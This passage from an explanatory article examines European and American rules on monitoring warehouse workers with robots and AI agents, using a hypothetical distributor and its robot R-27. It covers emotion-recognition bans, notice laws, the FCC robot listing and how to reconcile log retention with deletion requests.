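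Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which appears to have reduced the fine to €15 million in December 2025. A lower fine can mean that the court rejected some of the regulator's findings, so employers should read the judgment before relying on any of them.

The distributor's robots could raise the same concerns as the scanners in this case. If the fleet software records each time R-27 waits for a packer to clear station 7, it also records interruptions to her work to the second. Collecting this data to fix a blocked aisle may be justified, but sorting it by packer would recreate much of what the CNIL objected to.

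The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025, and the Omnibus didn't postpone it. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces, voices or typing rhythm, except for medical or safety reasons. The distributor couldn't use R-27's camera to judge whether a picker looked bored. The ban doesn't cover a system that detects a drowsy forklift driver, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. Software that looks for anger in the wording of an email probably falls outside the ban too, because text alone isn't biometric data, but the GDPR still applies.

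Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that European law would probably prohibit Meta's recording. Italy explicitly forbids electronic monitoring to track employees' productivity, and German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime, according to iTnews.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people, such as delivery couriers, who find work through digital labour platforms. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, and from collecting data while workers aren't working or offering to work. A human has to make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review. These rules address the automatic deactivations that earlier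 research found among ride-hailing drivers. The directive would protect a courier who delivers the distributor's gloves through a platform, but not the distributor's own pickers, because the firm isn't a labour platform.

### American rules

American employers face fewer limits. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that federal law sets no limit on worker surveillance and that state laws at most require employers to inform workers in broad terms. This is a fair summary of the rules on office computers, but there are some exceptions. An employer whose robot recorded a private conversation between two packers could break federal wiretap law if neither packer had agreed. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before collecting scans of people's faces or fingerprints. California gives employees of larger businesses rights to see and delete some of their data.

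Connecticut, Delaware and New York have laws that specifically require employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring. Connecticut employers must give prior written notice of the kinds of monitoring they may use. Delaware employers can either give notice once and have the worker acknowledge it, or show a notice each day the worker uses the company's email or internet. New York employers must give written notice when they hire someone, get the new worker's acknowledgment, and post a copy of the notice. New York's penalties start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for a third violation.

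New York's law exempts some processes that manage email or internet traffic if they don't target a particular person and are used only to maintain or protect a computer system. The distributor's security log might qualify if the firm operated there. Once Callan asked for Tait's response times, the firm would be targeting one person for a purpose other than protection, and the exemption would no longer apply. It is unclear under these laws whether a message that an employee types to an AI agent counts as monitored communication, so giving notice is safer.

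California went further in September 2026 and banned employers from leaving dismissal decisions to AI alone. A human decision is a safeguard only if the person making it has the time, evidence and authority to disagree with the AI. If Callan clicked "accept" on a recommendation to dismiss Tait for an 11-minute average without finding out about the lunch breaks, she would be approving the dismissal without using her own judgment.

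The Federal Communications Commission's listing of foreign-made robots, dated 28 July 2026, restricts imports and sales, not how employers use the machines. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* says the listing covers mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, including any docking station, and operate at a distance from a human operator. They must also have a sensor that perceives their surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection.

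If the distributor wanted a new foreign-made model similar to R-27 for an American warehouse, the robot would probably fall under this definition. Video at 4 megabits a second is 20 times the connection threshold. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* says some automated warehouse vehicles may fall outside the definition, but it specifically includes autonomous mobile robots and excludes robot arms fixed in one place.

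A robot assembled in the United States counts as domestic only if American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The Department of War can exempt a model or a class of robots. Imports solely for research and development are also exempt for now, according to Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*. The article cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Chinese-made models made up nearly 90% of humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, so American buyers of new models may have few alternatives at first.

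The government's reasons for the listing include an incident in which someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, according to National Law Review. The rule may make that kind of access less likely, but it doesn't protect a packer from her own employer, who could still film her all day with a robot built entirely in the United States.

### Keeping and deleting the same log

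Suppose that in 2028 the distributor starts using an agent that assigns routes based on how fast each picker works. The AI Act would then require the firm to keep the agent's event log for at least six months. In the second month, a picker asks the firm to delete everything in the log about her.

The GDPR and the AI Act conflict less than they seem to. The GDPR lets a firm refuse a request to delete personal data that another law requires it to keep. The AI Act requires a log of relevant events, not a copy of everything that passed through an AI agent. The firm could therefore refuse to delete the entry showing which route a picker got and which model version chose it, but it would need another reason to keep a message in which she said her back hurt.

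The Machinery Regulation limits how the records it requires may be used. The manufacturer's five-year and one-year logs exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Using them to count how often a particular warehouse worker steps in front of robots would go beyond that purpose, even though the firm has good reason to keep the data.

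The distributor could therefore set separate rules for each part of its records.

| Part of the records | Possible rule | What the firm might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, time, route assigned and any change by a supervisor | Keep for six months, with a code in place of the picker's name | Little, if the entries are complete |
| The list that links codes to names | Store it separately, open it only for a stated reason, and delete it with the log | The ability to answer a complaint that arrives later |
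| Messages that pickers typed to the agent | Delete after 14 days unless the firm is investigating an error | The explanation for an error that takes longer to appear |
| Robot video | Overwrite after three days, and keep clips of reported accidents | Evidence about an injury that someone reports late |

Replacing names with codes reduces casual snooping, but the records are usually still personal data. A manager who knows that only one picker worked in aisle F on Sunday can identify that picker's records without the list of names. Blurring faces in robot video has a similar weakness, and it may also remove evidence of which way somebody was looking before an accident.

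Tamper-proof logs that link their entries with codes can still identify an employee after the firm deletes the name, because the name's code remains. If the firm has 300 employees, anyone with a staff list can calculate the code for each name and see which one matches. The program should add a long random number to each name before calculating the code, and store that number with the name. Once the firm deletes both, guessing the name becomes impractical, and the chain of codes stays intact. The firm must also delete any copies in backups and at the vendor, or someone could recover the name from them.

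Detecting discrimination is harder to reconcile with early deletion. Suppose the routing agent gradually sends older pickers to the aisles with the heaviest boxes. To detect this, the firm must know the pickers' ages and follow their routes over many months, so it may never notice if it deletes this information early to protect their privacy. It could compare the routes by age group every month, while it still has the names, and then keep only the totals. That would work for a warehouse with 200 pickers, but if only four are over 60, the totals may identify them, and four is too few to show reliably whether the agent treats older workers differently.

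A complaint can also interrupt the deletion schedule. If a picker claims that the agent gave her heavier routes than her colleagues, the firm has to preserve her entries and enough of theirs to compare them. It should list the people, dates and fields covered, and review the list every few months. Otherwise, one dispute may keep the whole log in storage for years, including unrelated messages about sore backs and sick children.
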